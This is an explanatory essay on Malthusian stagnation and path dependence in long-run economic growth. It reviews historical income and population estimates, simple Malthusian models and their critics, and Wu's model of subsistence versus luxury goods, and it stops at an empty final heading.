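# Malthusian stagnation and whether long-run economic growth depends on its history

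## Living standards before 1800 and what it means for growth to depend on history

Malthusian stagnation is the long period before about 1800 when technical progress brought no lasting rise in income per person. It is named after Thomas Robert Malthus, an English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until the food supply limits it. Over the previous five thousand years, people learned to work iron, bred better crops and built ships that crossed oceans, and their numbers rose at least fiftyfold. Yet the typical farmer or craftsman of 1800 probably lived little better than one of 3000 BC. Between 1820 and 2020, average world income rose nearly fourteenfold.

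Economists and historians disagree about what held incomes down for so long, and at least as much about why they eventually rose. Some think growth had been accelerating for millennia and its arrival was inevitable. Others think the economy switched from one kind to another, or that growth depended on a run of luck that a different war or king could have ended. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of the figures, which are much less certain than they look in the usual charts, and a more exact definition of what it means for growth to depend on history.

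### Output, population and income per person

Total output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Dividing it by population gives income per person, the usual rough measure of living standards. World output grew about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820, nearly tripling, according to HumanProgress, a data website of the Cato Institute. Population roughly doubled over the same period, so most of the extra output supported extra people, and income per person rose much less than total output.

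The table gives orders of magnitude. The historical population ranges come from the U.S. Census Bureau's comparison of published estimates, and the current figure comes from its *World Population Day* (2026). The incomes for AD 1 and 1800 come from HumanProgress' *Global income is rising*. Most of the other cells are calculated by multiplication and division, and the present-day income is calculated by applying the rise since 1820 to the earlier level.

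| Date | Population (millions) | Income per person (2011 dollars) | Total output (2011 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 1–10 | unknown, perhaps as in AD 1 | under 10 billion, if so |
| AD 1 | 170–400 | about 800 | 140–320 billion |
| 1500 | 425–540 | about 800–1,000 | about 430 billion |
| 1800 | 813–1,125 | about 1,140 | 0.9–1.3 trillion |
| Now | about 8,200 | roughly 15,000 | more than 120 trillion |

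On these figures, income per person grew about 0.02% a year over the eighteen centuries to 1800 and has grown about 1.3% a year since 1820.

Very few of the table's figures for the years before 1800 are measurements. The standard world output series, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, combines three sources: World Bank data from 1990 onward, Maddison Project growth rates for 1820 to 1990, and estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison for earlier years. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry (2023) describes the early population figures as educated guesswork. The database he prefers has a stated margin of error of 10% for 1800, 75% for AD 1 and 95% for 10,000 BC.

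The early income estimates are weaker still. Maddison assumed that any sufficiently poor society lived on about $400 a year per person in 1990 prices. Of his 27 figures for countries and regions in AD 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450. In *A. Maddison*, a review of Maddison's last book, the economic historian Gregory Clark calls the numbers before 1820 "fictions" and points out that a floor of $700 would have removed all growth between AD 1 and 1820 from the estimates. He also thinks $400 is far too low. It would buy about 0.75 kg of bread a day, or 1,500 calories, with nothing left for clothes or fuel. Surviving groups of hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators ate a median of 2,340 calories a day, and English farm labourers in the 1440s earned the equivalent of 9 kg of bread for a day's work.

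The economist Brad DeLong started instead from population in a 1998 paper that later appeared as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). European settlers in the Americas, with plenty of land and food, roughly doubled their numbers every generation, or about 2.5% a year, while world population grew by 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and 1345. DeLong concluded that most people had barely enough to keep their numbers from falling. He then used the relation between income and population growth after 1820 to estimate earlier incomes, in dollars, from earlier population growth. He acknowledged that without data "we can make data up out of thin air". The procedure may well give the right answer, but citing the resulting series as proof of Malthusian stagnation is circular because the series assumes Malthus's theory.

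Skeletons provide evidence of living standards that does not depend on DeLong's or Clark's assumptions about income, since better-fed children grow taller. The two also disagree about height levels. DeLong puts preindustrial men at about 63 inches (160 cm), which he takes as a sign of dire poverty. Clark reports a median of 166 cm for a range of societies in AD 1000 and earlier, against 168 cm for Englishmen around 1820, and concludes that early people were not nearly as poor as Maddison thought. Neither finds a sustained rise in height between the coming of agriculture and the industrial age. This lack of a trend is better supported than any particular dollar estimate of income.

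New kinds of goods also make modern incomes hard to compare with earlier ones. DeLong estimates that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and no price index can measure what a medieval peasant would have paid for antibiotics. He multiplied modern incomes by four to allow for this and admitted that the factor was somewhat arbitrary. Newberry prefers the series without this adjustment.

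### What "stagnation" does and does not mean

For a few countries, historians can make much better estimates than Maddison could, because records of wages, prices, harvests and taxes survive. The resulting national series are far from flat.

Holland and England are the important cases. In *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts*, van Zanden and Bolt fit trend lines through every annual estimate and find that income per person rose by about 0.2% a year in Holland from 1348 to 1807 and 0.17% a year in England from 1270 to 1822. Over four and a half centuries, growth of 0.2% a year multiplies income by about two and a half. They were answering the historical sociologist Jack Goldstone, who reads the same Dutch data as a burst of growth followed by two flat centuries. He notes that Holland's income in 1800–07 was just 4.4% above its level in the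 1590s. Van Zanden and Bolt object that picking out decades exploits the noise in the data. The noise is certainly large, since the series, taken literally, has Dutch income falling 15.6% in 1546 and rising 24.2% in 1547.

For Holland their case looks good, since the trend is positive and of similar size in each period they test. The English evidence supports it less well. Their own estimate of English growth from 1353 to 1663 is 0.016% a year, or about 5% over three centuries. Nearly all the English growth after the Black Death came later, at 0.79% a year from 1664 to 1707 and 0.32% a year from then to 1822. A single trend line through the whole period fits tolerably well but hides these changes in the growth rate.

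Estimates of income growth before 1800 depend as much on the method as on the period. Historians estimate that England's income rose by 150% between 1250 and 1820 when they add up the output of each industry, but by only 50% when they infer income from wages and the share of people living in towns. Most other European series before 1800 use the indirect method, so they probably understate growth. The long Chinese series shows income falling by 40% between 1020 and 1850, but it uses grain harvests to represent almost three-quarters of the economy and leaves out silk, tea, printing and shipping.

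"Stagnation" here means that the typical person's income had no upward trend that both lasted and spread across the world. Elites did well throughout, and incomes in some places rose for generations, though they usually fell back. The economist Jón Steinsson mentions ancient Greece and Rome as examples of these "efflorescences". The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which reports on new series for 13 countries that reach back before the Industrial Revolution, finds pockets of growth before 1820 but an acceleration of the world economy only after that date.

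### Productivity, land and growth regimes

Productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of land, labour and capital. It rises when people find a better crop rotation or loom. Clearing more fields or working longer hours raises output but not productivity.

In a farming economy, land is the input that people cannot easily increase, and this produces diminishing returns to labour: each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. The first families in a valley take the good soil by the river, and their grandchildren's neighbours plough the hillside. A common way to write this, leaving capital out, is

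*y* = *A* × (*T*/*L*)^*a*

where *y* is income per person, *A* productivity, *T* the amount of land, *L* the number of workers (here a fixed share of the population) and *a* a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much land matters. If *a* is one half, doubling the population on the same land cuts income per person by 29%.

The same formula shows how technology can improve without raising living standards. DeLong suggests in *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"* that before 1500 technology improved by about 5% a century while population grew by about 10%. If *a* is one half, 10% more people lower income per person by a little under 5%, which almost exactly cancels the gain from technology. The formula does not explain why population should have grown by just that much.

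English wages show diminishing returns to labour. Steinsson reports that from 1250 to 1300, population grew and real wages fell. Population then shrank until about 1450, in large part because of the Black Death, and wages rose. When population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were roughly back to their 1300 levels. Such movements along the curve relating wages to the number of workers can occur without any change in productivity. A rise in productivity shifts the curve, so that the same number of workers earn more, and Steinsson and his co-authors date the start of that shift to around 1600.

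A growth regime is a long period in which the same mechanism governs growth and keeps it within a characteristic range. Showing that two periods are separate regimes therefore requires evidence that different mechanisms drove growth in each, not just that growth rates differed. Newberry gives typical population growth rates of about zero for hunter-gatherers, 0.1% a year for the agricultural age and 1% a year since the Industrial Revolution. These averages alone do not establish three regimes, because a smoothly accelerating curve cut into three pieces would also produce three different averages. Newberry himself warns that his transitions need not mean that anything special happened at those dates.

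### Whether, when and where

"History matters" is true of nearly everything, so we learn little from it. Scott Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, makes the idea more precise by modelling it with coloured balls in an urn.

An urn holds one maroon ball and one brown. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the opposite colour. Each draw changes the odds of the next, so the past matters at every step. Yet the urn always drifts towards half and half, whatever mix it starts with, even ninety maroon balls and ten brown. This happens because a surplus of maroon makes maroon draws likelier, and those add brown.

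If we instead add a ball of the *same* colour as the one drawn, each draw makes that colour more likely to be drawn again, and the urn can settle at 80% maroon, or 63%, or any other share. The outcome is history-dependent, meaning that it differs according to starting conditions or past events. But the order of those events makes no difference. Three maroon draws and then a brown leave the same urn as a brown and then three maroons, and each sequence has a probability of one in twenty.

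Order matters only if the rule is something like "once a colour comes up twice in a row, add only that colour from then on." Drawing two maroons and then two browns now leads to an almost entirely maroon urn, while the reverse order leads to an almost entirely brown one. An outcome of this kind is path-dependent, and early accidents can have permanent effects. Economists often use the term more loosely. Puffert's *Path Dependence* applies it wherever outcomes depend on the path of earlier outcomes and not simply on current conditions, which would cover the second urn as well. Page's narrower usage suits arguments about the Industrial Revolution better, because some historians say only that Britain had the right ingredients, while others say that the ingredients had to arrive in a particular order.

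Page also explains that a system's long-run pattern is the same wherever it began if it has a finite number of possible states, fixed rules for moving between them, and a way to get from any state to any other. Someone who believes that history determined the long-run state of the world economy therefore has to say which of these conditions fails. Page's example is the settlement of the American West. Which regions people settled in 1852 depended on where others had gone in the previous three years, but California would probably be the most populous state today even if nobody had found gold at Sutter's Mill.

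The same separation is needed for modern growth, because people tend to confuse whether it would begin with when and where it would begin. Suppose the world has ten regions, and each has a one in a thousand chance every year of discovering whatever starts modern growth, which then spreads to the rest. The chance that all ten fail for a thousand years is less than one in twenty thousand, so growth is almost certain to begin within that time. The date is much harder to predict, since there is a one in twenty chance that growth starts within about five years and a one in twenty chance that it takes about three centuries or more. Each region is equally likely to be first. A historian in the region where growth began could accurately describe the lucky accidents that led to it, but growth would almost certainly have begun eventually without them.

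That result depends on the odds staying constant. If they halve every century, perhaps because forests run out or rulers get better at suppressing novelty, there is about a 13% chance that growth never comes. If they stay constant but are ten thousand times smaller, growth is still mathematically certain, but the average wait is a million years. Anyone arguing that modern growth was inevitable therefore has to show that the chance of a breakthrough was reasonably large and did not shrink over time. A list of the accidents that led to Britain's breakthrough cannot show whether this was so.

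## The Malthusian explanation: population growth absorbed technical progress

By DeLong's rough figures, population growth before 1500 almost exactly cancelled the gains from better technology. The Malthusian explanation is that better technology raised incomes, higher incomes led to more births and fewer deaths, and population grew until the extra people had used up the gain.

### From Malthus to Clark

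Malthus wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) against William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who blamed human misery on bad government and expected better institutions to cure it. He assumed only that people need food and that sexual desire will persist. He argued that unchecked population grows by multiplication, while the food supply grows only by addition. If a population doubles every generation and the harvest grows each generation by the size of the first harvest, then after five generations there are 32 times as many people and six times as much food. Something must therefore constantly hold population down, and Malthus said it was misery and vice.

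Malthus distinguished positive checks, which raise deaths (such as famine, plague and war), from preventive checks, which lower births (such as late marriage and celibacy). *The Malthusian Trap*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, notes that Malthus's second edition let the subsistence income differ between countries, so the theory no longer implied that everyone lived equally close to starvation.

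Clark gives the modern version in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a draft chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). He assumes that birth rates rise with living standards, that death rates fall with them, and that living standards fall as population grows. He bases the last assumption on diminishing returns to fixed land, rather than on Malthus's claim that food production grows only arithmetically. Clark starts by noting that world population grew from perhaps 100,000 in 130,000 BC to 770 million in 1800, which requires an average of only 2.005 surviving children per woman, although women can bear twelve or more. In six European populations, the average between 1300 and 1800 ranged from 1.93 in Iceland to 2.095 in Norway.

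These averages show that something limited population, but not that income did. Any species that has neither died out nor covered the planet after thousands of generations must have averaged very close to two surviving offspring per female, regardless of why the others died.

Clark accepts that technology advanced. When an English ship reached Tahiti in 1767, the crew could buy a 20-pound pig with a three-inch nail because the islanders had no metal. But he argues that technical advance before 1800 "produced people, not wealth". English farm labourers around 1800 ate bread, a little cheese and bacon fat, went to bed at dark because they could not afford candles, and hoped for one new set of clothes a year.

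### How income returns to its old level

The simplest version of the model has one good, which we can think of as grain. It uses the earlier formula for income per person, with land now written *Z* and the exponent *α*, and adds a rule for population growth:

*y* = *A* × (*Z*/*L*)^*α*

*n* = *δ* × ln(*y*/*ȳ*)

Here *n* is the yearly growth rate of population and ln is the natural logarithm. The zero-growth income *ȳ* is the income per person at which population stays constant, and the population response *δ* measures how strongly population growth rises with income. If *δ* is 0.06, population grows by nearly 0.6% a year when income is 10% above *ȳ*.

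Suppose productivity *A* and land *Z* stay fixed. If income is above *ȳ*, population grows, each person has less land to work with, and income falls. If income is below *ȳ*, population shrinks and income rises. Either way the economy ends up with *y* = *ȳ*. Putting *ȳ* into the first formula and solving for the number of people gives the long-run population:

*L*\* = *Z* × (*A*/*ȳ*)^(1/*α*)

For example, suppose *α* is 0.5 and a better plough raises productivity by 10%. Income immediately rises by 10%. Population then grows until it is 1.1² = 1.21 times its old size, when income is back at its old level. Doubling the land would likewise eventually double the population and leave income per person unchanged. In this model, technology and land determine the long-run population, while long-run income per person depends on the birth and death rates at each income.

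In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) derive the same result from parents' choices. In their model, each child has one parent, and parents spend a fixed share of their income on children. Population is constant when each parent can afford exactly one child, so the zero-growth income equals the cost of raising a child divided by that share. If raising a child costs 20 bushels of grain and parents spend a fifth of their income on children, the zero-growth income is 100 bushels.

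The economic historian Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, doubts that parents would behave like this. He asks why people who can plan ahead would spend a higher income on more children, which lowers future incomes, rather than on fewer, better-provided ones. Part of the answer is that one family's extra child hardly lowers wages, and other families bear most of that loss. Persson accepts that overpopulation can arise this way, but thinks western Europeans mostly avoided it by adjusting when and whether they married. The fixed share is only an assumption, and demographic records are needed to test whether births and deaths followed income.

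The zero-growth income can be well above bare survival. Clark points out that England's population was stable around 1400, when farm labourers earned the equivalent of 18 pounds of wheat a day, and around 1650, when they earned 9. Two pounds a day would have kept a labourer alive and fit for work. But if both wages were zero-growth incomes, the zero-growth income halved in 250 years. If any income earned while population was stable counts as the zero-growth income, the theory is hard to refute unless independent evidence shows whether births or deaths at a given income had changed.

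### Which disasters made people richer

The model oddly implies that neither wasteful nor good government could permanently change living standards. Clark imagines a king who takes a tenth of everyone's income and wastes it on palaces. The tax works like a 10% fall in productivity. People become poorer, deaths exceed births, and the population shrinks until after-tax income is back where it started. With *α* at 0.5, the population ends up 19% smaller.

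In the published book, Clark went further and called war, disorder, harvest failures and collapsed infrastructure "the friends of mankind before 1800". The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib's *Malthus on Stilts* (2007) that this misreads the model. He explained that when a harvest failure lowers productivity, income falls, people starve, and the survivors eventually return only to the old income. The zero-growth income increases only if something raises deaths or lowers births *at a given income*.

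Caplan is right about worse harvests, but Clark's argument about public granaries is different and more convincing. Clark says granaries lowered living standards in the long run because they reduced famine deaths at any given average income. By that reasoning, harvests that vary more from year to year but are no worse on average could raise average income by killing people in the bad years.

### Steady progress raises income only once

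The explanation so far assumes that productivity rises once and then stops. In the 1980s, Persson and the economist Peter Skott worked out what happens if it keeps rising, because they saw that European populations had grown for centuries. Incomes therefore could not have been at the level where population growth is zero.

Let productivity grow at a constant rate *g*. With land fixed, the first formula implies that income per person grows at the rate *g* − *αn*. Progress pushes income up and the growing population pushes it down. As long as progress is winning, income rises, which speeds up population growth until the two forces balance at *n* = *g*/*α*. Putting this into the rule for population growth gives

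*δ* × ln(*y*/*ȳ*) = *g*/*α*, and so ln(*y*/*ȳ*) = *g*/(*αδ*)

Because the right-hand side is constant, steady progress keeps income a fixed percentage above *ȳ* but does not make it grow. This also explains DeLong's figures. If productivity grows by 0.05% a year, or 5% a century, and *α* is 0.5, population growth must settle at 0.1% a year, or 10% a century.

The table shows the size of this lasting premium for *α* = 0.5 and two values of the population response.

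| Productivity growth per year | Population growth per year | Income above *ȳ* if *δ* = 0.06 | Income above *ȳ* if *δ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 18% | 172% |

For income to keep rising, either productivity growth must itself keep speeding up or the zero-growth income must rise.

Persson uses his result to argue against Clark, and adds evidence that people lived well above subsistence. Even conservative estimates put Roman income at more than twice the conventional minimum of $400 a year in 1990 prices, and English income in 1688 was about three and a half times that minimum. Steady progress cannot explain a gap of this size, because with a population response of 0.06, productivity would have had to grow by nearly 4% a year. The English zero-growth income must have been far above $400, as Clark's wheat wages also imply.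 Persson's figures are therefore good evidence against universal near-starvation, but they are consistent with the Malthusian model.

A rising trend in income is a bigger problem for the model. In Van Zanden and Bolt's trend for England, income rises to about two and a half times its 1270 level by 1822. If the zero-growth income (the income at which population stays constant) did not change and the population response to income was 0.06, yearly productivity growth would have had to rise by almost three percentage points to produce this increase. Defenders of the model can argue that the zero-growth income rose, that population responded much more weakly, or that the income estimates are wrong.

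Clark's income estimates start from the daily wages of adult men and assume that the number of days worked per year never changed. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Clark's Malthus delusion*, reject that assumption. They add up what English farms and industries produced and find that the economy slowly grew richer. If people came to work more days a year, yearly incomes could rise while daily wages stayed constant, so the two kinds of estimate conflict less than they seem to. Part of the extra income would then have come from extra work.

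### Plague, war and late marriage

The zero-growth income rises when the death rate at each income rises. If an additional fraction *m* of the population dies every year, the rule for population growth becomes *n* = *δ* × ln(*y*/*ȳ*) − *m*, and population is constant when ln(*y*/*ȳ*) = *m*/*δ*. With a response of *δ* = 0.06, six extra deaths per thousand people a year raise long-run income by about 10%. Later marriage has the same effect if it reduces births by six per thousand people a year.

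Late marriage made people richer and longer-lived, while disease made the survivors richer but shortened lives. This is because life expectancy at birth in a stable population is one divided by the birth rate. At 30 births per thousand people it is 33 years, and at 55 per thousand, the rate Clark gives for modern Niger, it would be 18.

Voigtländer and Voth (2013), in *The Three Horsemen of Riches*, use higher mortality to explain why Europe pulled ahead of China before industrialisation. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europeans, and English wages roughly doubled. In the simple model population would have recovered and wages would have fallen all the way back. Voigtländer and Voth argue that in Europe high wages themselves kept deaths high, in three ways:

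- **Cities.** Richer people spend a smaller share of their income on food and more on manufactured goods, which Europeans mostly made in towns. Life expectancy was typically 50% higher in the countryside than in European cities.
- **War.** Higher incomes gave rulers more to tax, and they spent it on fighting. Armies killed mainly by carrying disease. One force of 6,000 men marching from La Rochelle to northern Italy spread a plague that may have killed a million people.
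- **Trade.** Richer people also traded more, and ships carried germs. A ship from the Levant brought plague to Marseille in 1720, and about 50,000 of the city's 90,000 inhabitants died.

If deaths rise steeply enough with income over some range, births and deaths can balance at two stable incomes. People are poor at the lower income, but their mortality is fairly low, and lower than at the higher income. A threshold separates the two. If a large shock pushes an economy above it, the economy moves to the higher income and stays there.

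Voigtländer and Voth used parameters from European history to simulate how deaths from war, trade and city life affected income. In the simulation, yearly birth and death rates rise from 3% to about 3.8% of the population, and the share of people living in cities rises from 2.5% to 8.2%. By 1700 war adds 0.75 percentage points to the death rate, trade 0.25 and city life 0.15. Income per person ends up about 25% higher than in an economy without these extra deaths, close to Maddison's estimate of 30% growth in western Europe between 1500 and 1700. Technical progress alone could not have raised income this much, because in their model it would have had to run at about 0.7% a year. They say no economy reached that pace before the late nineteenth century, and the usual estimate for this period is about 0.1%.

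In China, the comparison case, cities were no deadlier than the countryside, partly because people carted human waste out to the fields as fertiliser. Wars were at most a quarter as frequent. With Chinese parameters, the simulation has only one stable income, and the gains from the same plague disappear.

The close match to European history is weaker evidence than it seems, because Voigtländer and Voth set the war parameters so that war's effect would peak in the mid-seventeenth century and took the size of the trade effect from research on HIV in modern Africa. But the urban share still reaches about 6% when they drop the trade effect and use their lowest figure for war, so the mechanism does not depend on the most generous numbers. Southern Europe is harder to explain, because it also had plague, war and crowded cities, yet craftsmen there did not keep their wage gains, and Italy, alone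 in Europe, was no richer in 1700 than in 1500. Voigtländer and Voth attribute only about half of England's rise in wages and urbanisation to their three causes, and much of the rest to late marriage.

Their paper also shows that a Malthusian need not believe in constant incomes. Clark's 2008 reply to reviewers, *In defense of the Malthusian interpretation of history*, lists Voth among the critics who held that world income rose between the Stone Age and 1800.

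### Did better technology produce people or income?

If the model is right, a society with better land or technology should have had more people per square kilometre but no higher income per person. Ashraf and Galor tested this across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They took population densities from the demographic historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones and incomes from Maddison.

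They needed a measure of technology that population had not caused, because a larger population may also produce more inventions. They used the number of years since most people in a country's present territory had taken up farming. Early farmers could feed specialists, and so got a head start in writing, metalwork and transport. They measured land productivity by combining the share of arable land with an index of soil quality and temperature. They also allowed for latitude, access to coasts and rivers, and differences between continents.

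In the full sample of 147 countries for 1500, 1% more time since the start of farming was associated with 1.09% higher population density, and 1% higher land productivity with 0.58% higher density. The effect of early farming was larger in earlier years, at 1.48% in AD 1000 and 1.93% in AD 1.

Early farming and dense population might still share a hidden cause, so Ashraf and Galor used only the variation in farming dates predicted by the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication in each region. In the 96 countries with data, this raised the estimated effect on population density in 1500 by about half, from 1.39% to 2.08%.

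Maddison's income estimates cover only 26 to 31 countries. The next table compares the effects on density and income within that smaller group.

| Effect of a 1% increase in | Year | On population density | On income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | 1500 | 1.34% | 0.16% |
| Years since farming began | 1000 | 0.83% | 0.07% |
| Years since farming began | AD 1 | 1.01% | 0.11% |
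| Land productivity | 1500 | 0.58% | 0.04% |
| Land productivity | 1000 | 0.36% | −0.02% |
| Land productivity | AD 1 | 0.68% | 0.00% |

The effects on density are all statistically significant, but none of the effects on income are. The pattern was similar when Ashraf and Galor replaced farming dates with an index of the technologies archaeologists have found in each region.

With so few countries, a real effect of early farming on income could be statistically insignificant. The data for 1500 are compatible with an effect as large as about 0.4%, though that would still be only a third of the estimated effect on population density. Sixteen of the 31 countries are European, and because the estimates allow for differences between continents, they rest largely on comparisons within Europe. An earlier study by the economist Louis Putterman found that countries with older agriculture were richer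 in 1500. Ashraf and Galor report that this result disappears when they compare countries only with others on the same continent, and they call it spurious. That is reasonable if the continents differed for reasons unrelated to early farming, but comparing only within continents also removes any income that a whole continent gained from farming early.

### Were the incomes Malthusian to begin with?

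If Maddison assumed that all poor societies lived at about the same level, then finding no link between technology and income in his estimates only reproduces that assumption.

Ashraf and Galor reply that Maddison implicitly denied doing this and that his figures for 1500 vary a good deal. They also reran the analysis giving less weight to countries that share an identical income figure. The effect of early farming on income rose slightly, to 0.17% in 1500, 0.12% in 1000 and 0.19% in AD 1. Weighting countries by population instead produced effects of 0.28%, 0.14% and 0.29%. These are still far smaller than the effects on population density.

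However, reweighting cannot restore differences that Maddison never recorded. If one figure is excluded, the richest society among those Clark counted for AD 1000 is at most 12.5% richer than the poorest, so no weighting could have revealed a large effect. The income results for AD 1 and 1000 are therefore very weak evidence.

The figures for 1500 are better, and any bias in them may run the other way. Clark complains that Maddison assumed better technology had raised living standards. Voigtländer and Voth note that Maddison estimated incomes partly from the size of towns. Technically advanced societies had more towns, so this would tend to make them look richer and hide a Malthusian pattern. Ashraf and Galor still found only a small effect in 1500, which is moderately good evidence for the model.

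The weak early figures matter most for judging a rival explanation that Ashraf and Galor consider, in which people moved to wherever technology was better until wages were equal everywhere. This migration would also make advanced regions denser but no richer than others, even if births and deaths did not respond to income. But every invention would raise incomes in all regions, whereas in the Malthusian model incomes return to their old level.

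To tell the two theories apart, Ashraf and Galor looked at changes over time. Regions whose technology improved more between 1000 BC and AD 1 became more densely populated over the next thousand years, while average income showed no growth. This seems to rule out the migration theory, but the absence of growth comes directly from Maddison's figures for AD 1 and 1000. Skeletons are better evidence. If inventions had been making people richer everywhere, average heights should have risen over the farming millennia, and neither DeLong nor Clark finds that they did.

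## Evolutionary explanations: selection among groups and among families

Skeletons show little beyond how well people ate as children. If villagers in 1700 ate as well as their ancestors had in 1200 but also had glass windows, linen shirts and fiddle music, their bones would look the same. The flat trend in heights is therefore good evidence that food per person did not rise for long, but weak evidence about other goods.

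The distinction matters because population growth may explain only the stagnation of food. In *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, Wu (2015) argues that it cannot explain why other comforts stagnated too, and that the missing cause was a kind of natural selection among societies. Other economists argue that selection among families helped end stagnation, because families with certain habits or genes left more descendants until there were enough such people for modern growth to begin. Either claim could be true without the other, since Wu's is about why people stayed poor rather than how they stopped being poor.

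### Bread and flowers

Lemin Wu, an economist at Peking University, divides what people consume into two kinds. Subsistence goods, which he calls bread, add relatively more to population growth. Luxury goods, which he calls flowers, add more to individual welfare than to population growth. The difference is one of degree, so beef is a luxury compared with potatoes but a subsistence good compared with diamonds.

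In the simplest version of his model, welfare *U* and population growth *n* are

*U* = *x*^(1−*β*) × *y*^*β*

*n* = *δ* × ln(*x*/*x̄*)

Here *x* is bread per person, *y* is luxuries per person, and *β* is the share of resources people devote to luxuries. Population stays constant when bread per person equals *x̄*. The population response is *δ*, as before, but population now responds to bread rather than to income as a whole. Producing either good takes land and labour, with the same diminishing returns. Productivity is *A* for bread and *B* for luxuries.

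In the one-good model, a plough that raised productivity by 10% eventually increased the population by 21% and left income per person unchanged. In Wu's model, the same plough leaves people worse off. The extra people bring bread per person back to its old level, but they also crowd the land that produces luxuries, so everyone ends up with 9% fewer luxuries. A 10% better loom does not increase the food supply, so population does not grow and everyone permanently has 10% more cloth.

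In the long run, then, population fixes bread per person but not luxuries per person, and welfare depends on the ratio of *B* to *A*. If luxury productivity grows at the rate *g_B* and subsistence productivity at the rate *g_A*, welfare grows at the rate

*β*(*g_B* − *g_A*)

The one-good model is the special case in which *β* is zero. With any larger *β*, stagnation requires the two kinds of productivity to grow at exactly the same rate. If *β* is 0.5, a difference of 0.014 percentage points a year doubles welfare in 10,000 years.

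Wu thinks such a balance would be an extraordinary coincidence. He estimates that population grew a thousandfold between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, which is near the top of the range that published estimates allow. Subsistence productivity would then have risen about thirtyfold, and luxury productivity would have had to rise by as much. Even if population grew only a hundredfold, both would have had to rise tenfold at the same pace. Since the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, population has grown about sixfold and world output about 150-fold.

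There are also reasons to expect luxury production to improve faster than farming. A weaver could keep a new technique secret more easily than a farmer, whose neighbours could see what he had planted. Workshops could also divide their work into more specialised tasks than farms could, and soil and climate limited workshops less. Luxuries may lose their value once everyone has them, but Wu rejects this as an explanation because preindustrial people lacked the goods themselves.

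Wu's model explains some history that the one-good model handles badly. Wu cites an estimate that income in Roman Italy reached $1,400 a year in 1990 prices by AD 150, a level the Netherlands reached only around 1700. In the one-good model, Rome's courts and markets could not have kept people rich for long, because population would have grown until incomes fell back. In Wu's model they could have, provided they helped craftsmen and merchants more than farmers. By the same logic, Wu rejects Clark's view that war and disorder were good for living standards, because they often destroyed more luxury than subsistence.

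### How migration could hold luxuries back

Wu's solution to the puzzle is group selection, in which the practices of groups that expand or send out migrants displace those of other groups. People learn these practices rather than inherit them through genes, and the process does not require anyone to sacrifice themselves for their group.

In a hypothetical world of many identical villages, people can move freely but cannot trade. One village discovers a better way to grow flowers. Life there becomes more pleasant, so people move in from the other villages until crowding makes it no better than anywhere else. The flower village now has more flowers per person than its neighbours but less bread. It has too little bread to replace its own population, so it has more deaths than births. Migrants from the other villages, which have more births than deaths, keep replacing the people it loses.

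Those migrants bring their own, inferior ways of growing flowers, and the flower village's discovery gradually gets lost among them. Hardly anyone leaves the village, so the discovery doesn't spread elsewhere either. A village that discovers a better way to make bread sends out its surplus people, who take the discovery with them. Better ways to make bread therefore spread further than better ways to make luxuries, even if people think of the latter more often.

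Let *D* be the difference between the flower village and its neighbours in ln(*B*/*A*). Migration equalises welfare when the flower village has less bread by a proportion of about *βD*. Its natural population growth is then lower by *βδD* a year, and immigrants arrive at the same rate. Each arrival moves the village's methods towards those of its neighbours in proportion to *D*, so the village's advantage shrinks by *βδD* × *D* = *βδD*² a year. The loss is therefore very small when *D* is small, but doubling *D* quadruples it.

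Wu then lets luxury productivity in two villages drift up and down at random. Selection prevents an upward trend in welfare if

*g* < (*k*/2) × (*βδ*)^(1/3) × (*σ*²)^(2/3)

In this formula, *g* is how much faster luxury productivity would grow than subsistence productivity if nobody migrated. The luxury share *β* and the population response *δ* are defined as before, *σ* is the standard deviation of the yearly random changes in luxury productivity, and *k* is a constant of about 0.78. The random changes matter because selection requires differences between villages.

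Wu's example uses *β* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and *σ* = 0.02, so *βδ* is 0.05, *σ*² is 0.0004 and the threshold is 0.00078, or 0.78 per thousand a year. Without selection, this rate would multiply welfare nearly fiftyfold in 10,000 years. Wu takes subsistence productivity to have grown by about 0.5 per thousand a year before the Industrial Revolution. On his numbers, luxury productivity could have tended to grow two and a half times as fast without making people better off.

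A population response of 0.1 is strong, and economists dispute how large it was. The next table shows what happens when the response is a tenth as strong, and when luxury productivity fluctuates half as much. The threshold in the first row is Wu's, and the other results are new calculations from his equations. Every row uses *β* = 0.5.

| Population response *δ* | Random changes *σ* | Threshold for *g*, per thousand a year | Typical gap between villages in *B*/*A* | Yearly immigration to the luxury-rich village |
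|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 16% | 0.73% of its population |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 37% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 10% | 0.46% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 22% | 0.10% |

Making the population response ten times weaker only about halves the threshold, because weaker migration lets villages become more different from one another, and each migrant then brings more unfamiliar methods. The dispute over the population response therefore matters fairly little for Wu's theory. The value of *σ* matters more. Halving it weakens the result slightly more than cutting the population response tenfold does, and Wu simply assumes a value for it in the example. The first row also requires a lot of migration, since a whole region would have to take in newcomers equal to 0.7% of its population every year for centuries. The weaker response requires much less.

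### A world of a hundred regions

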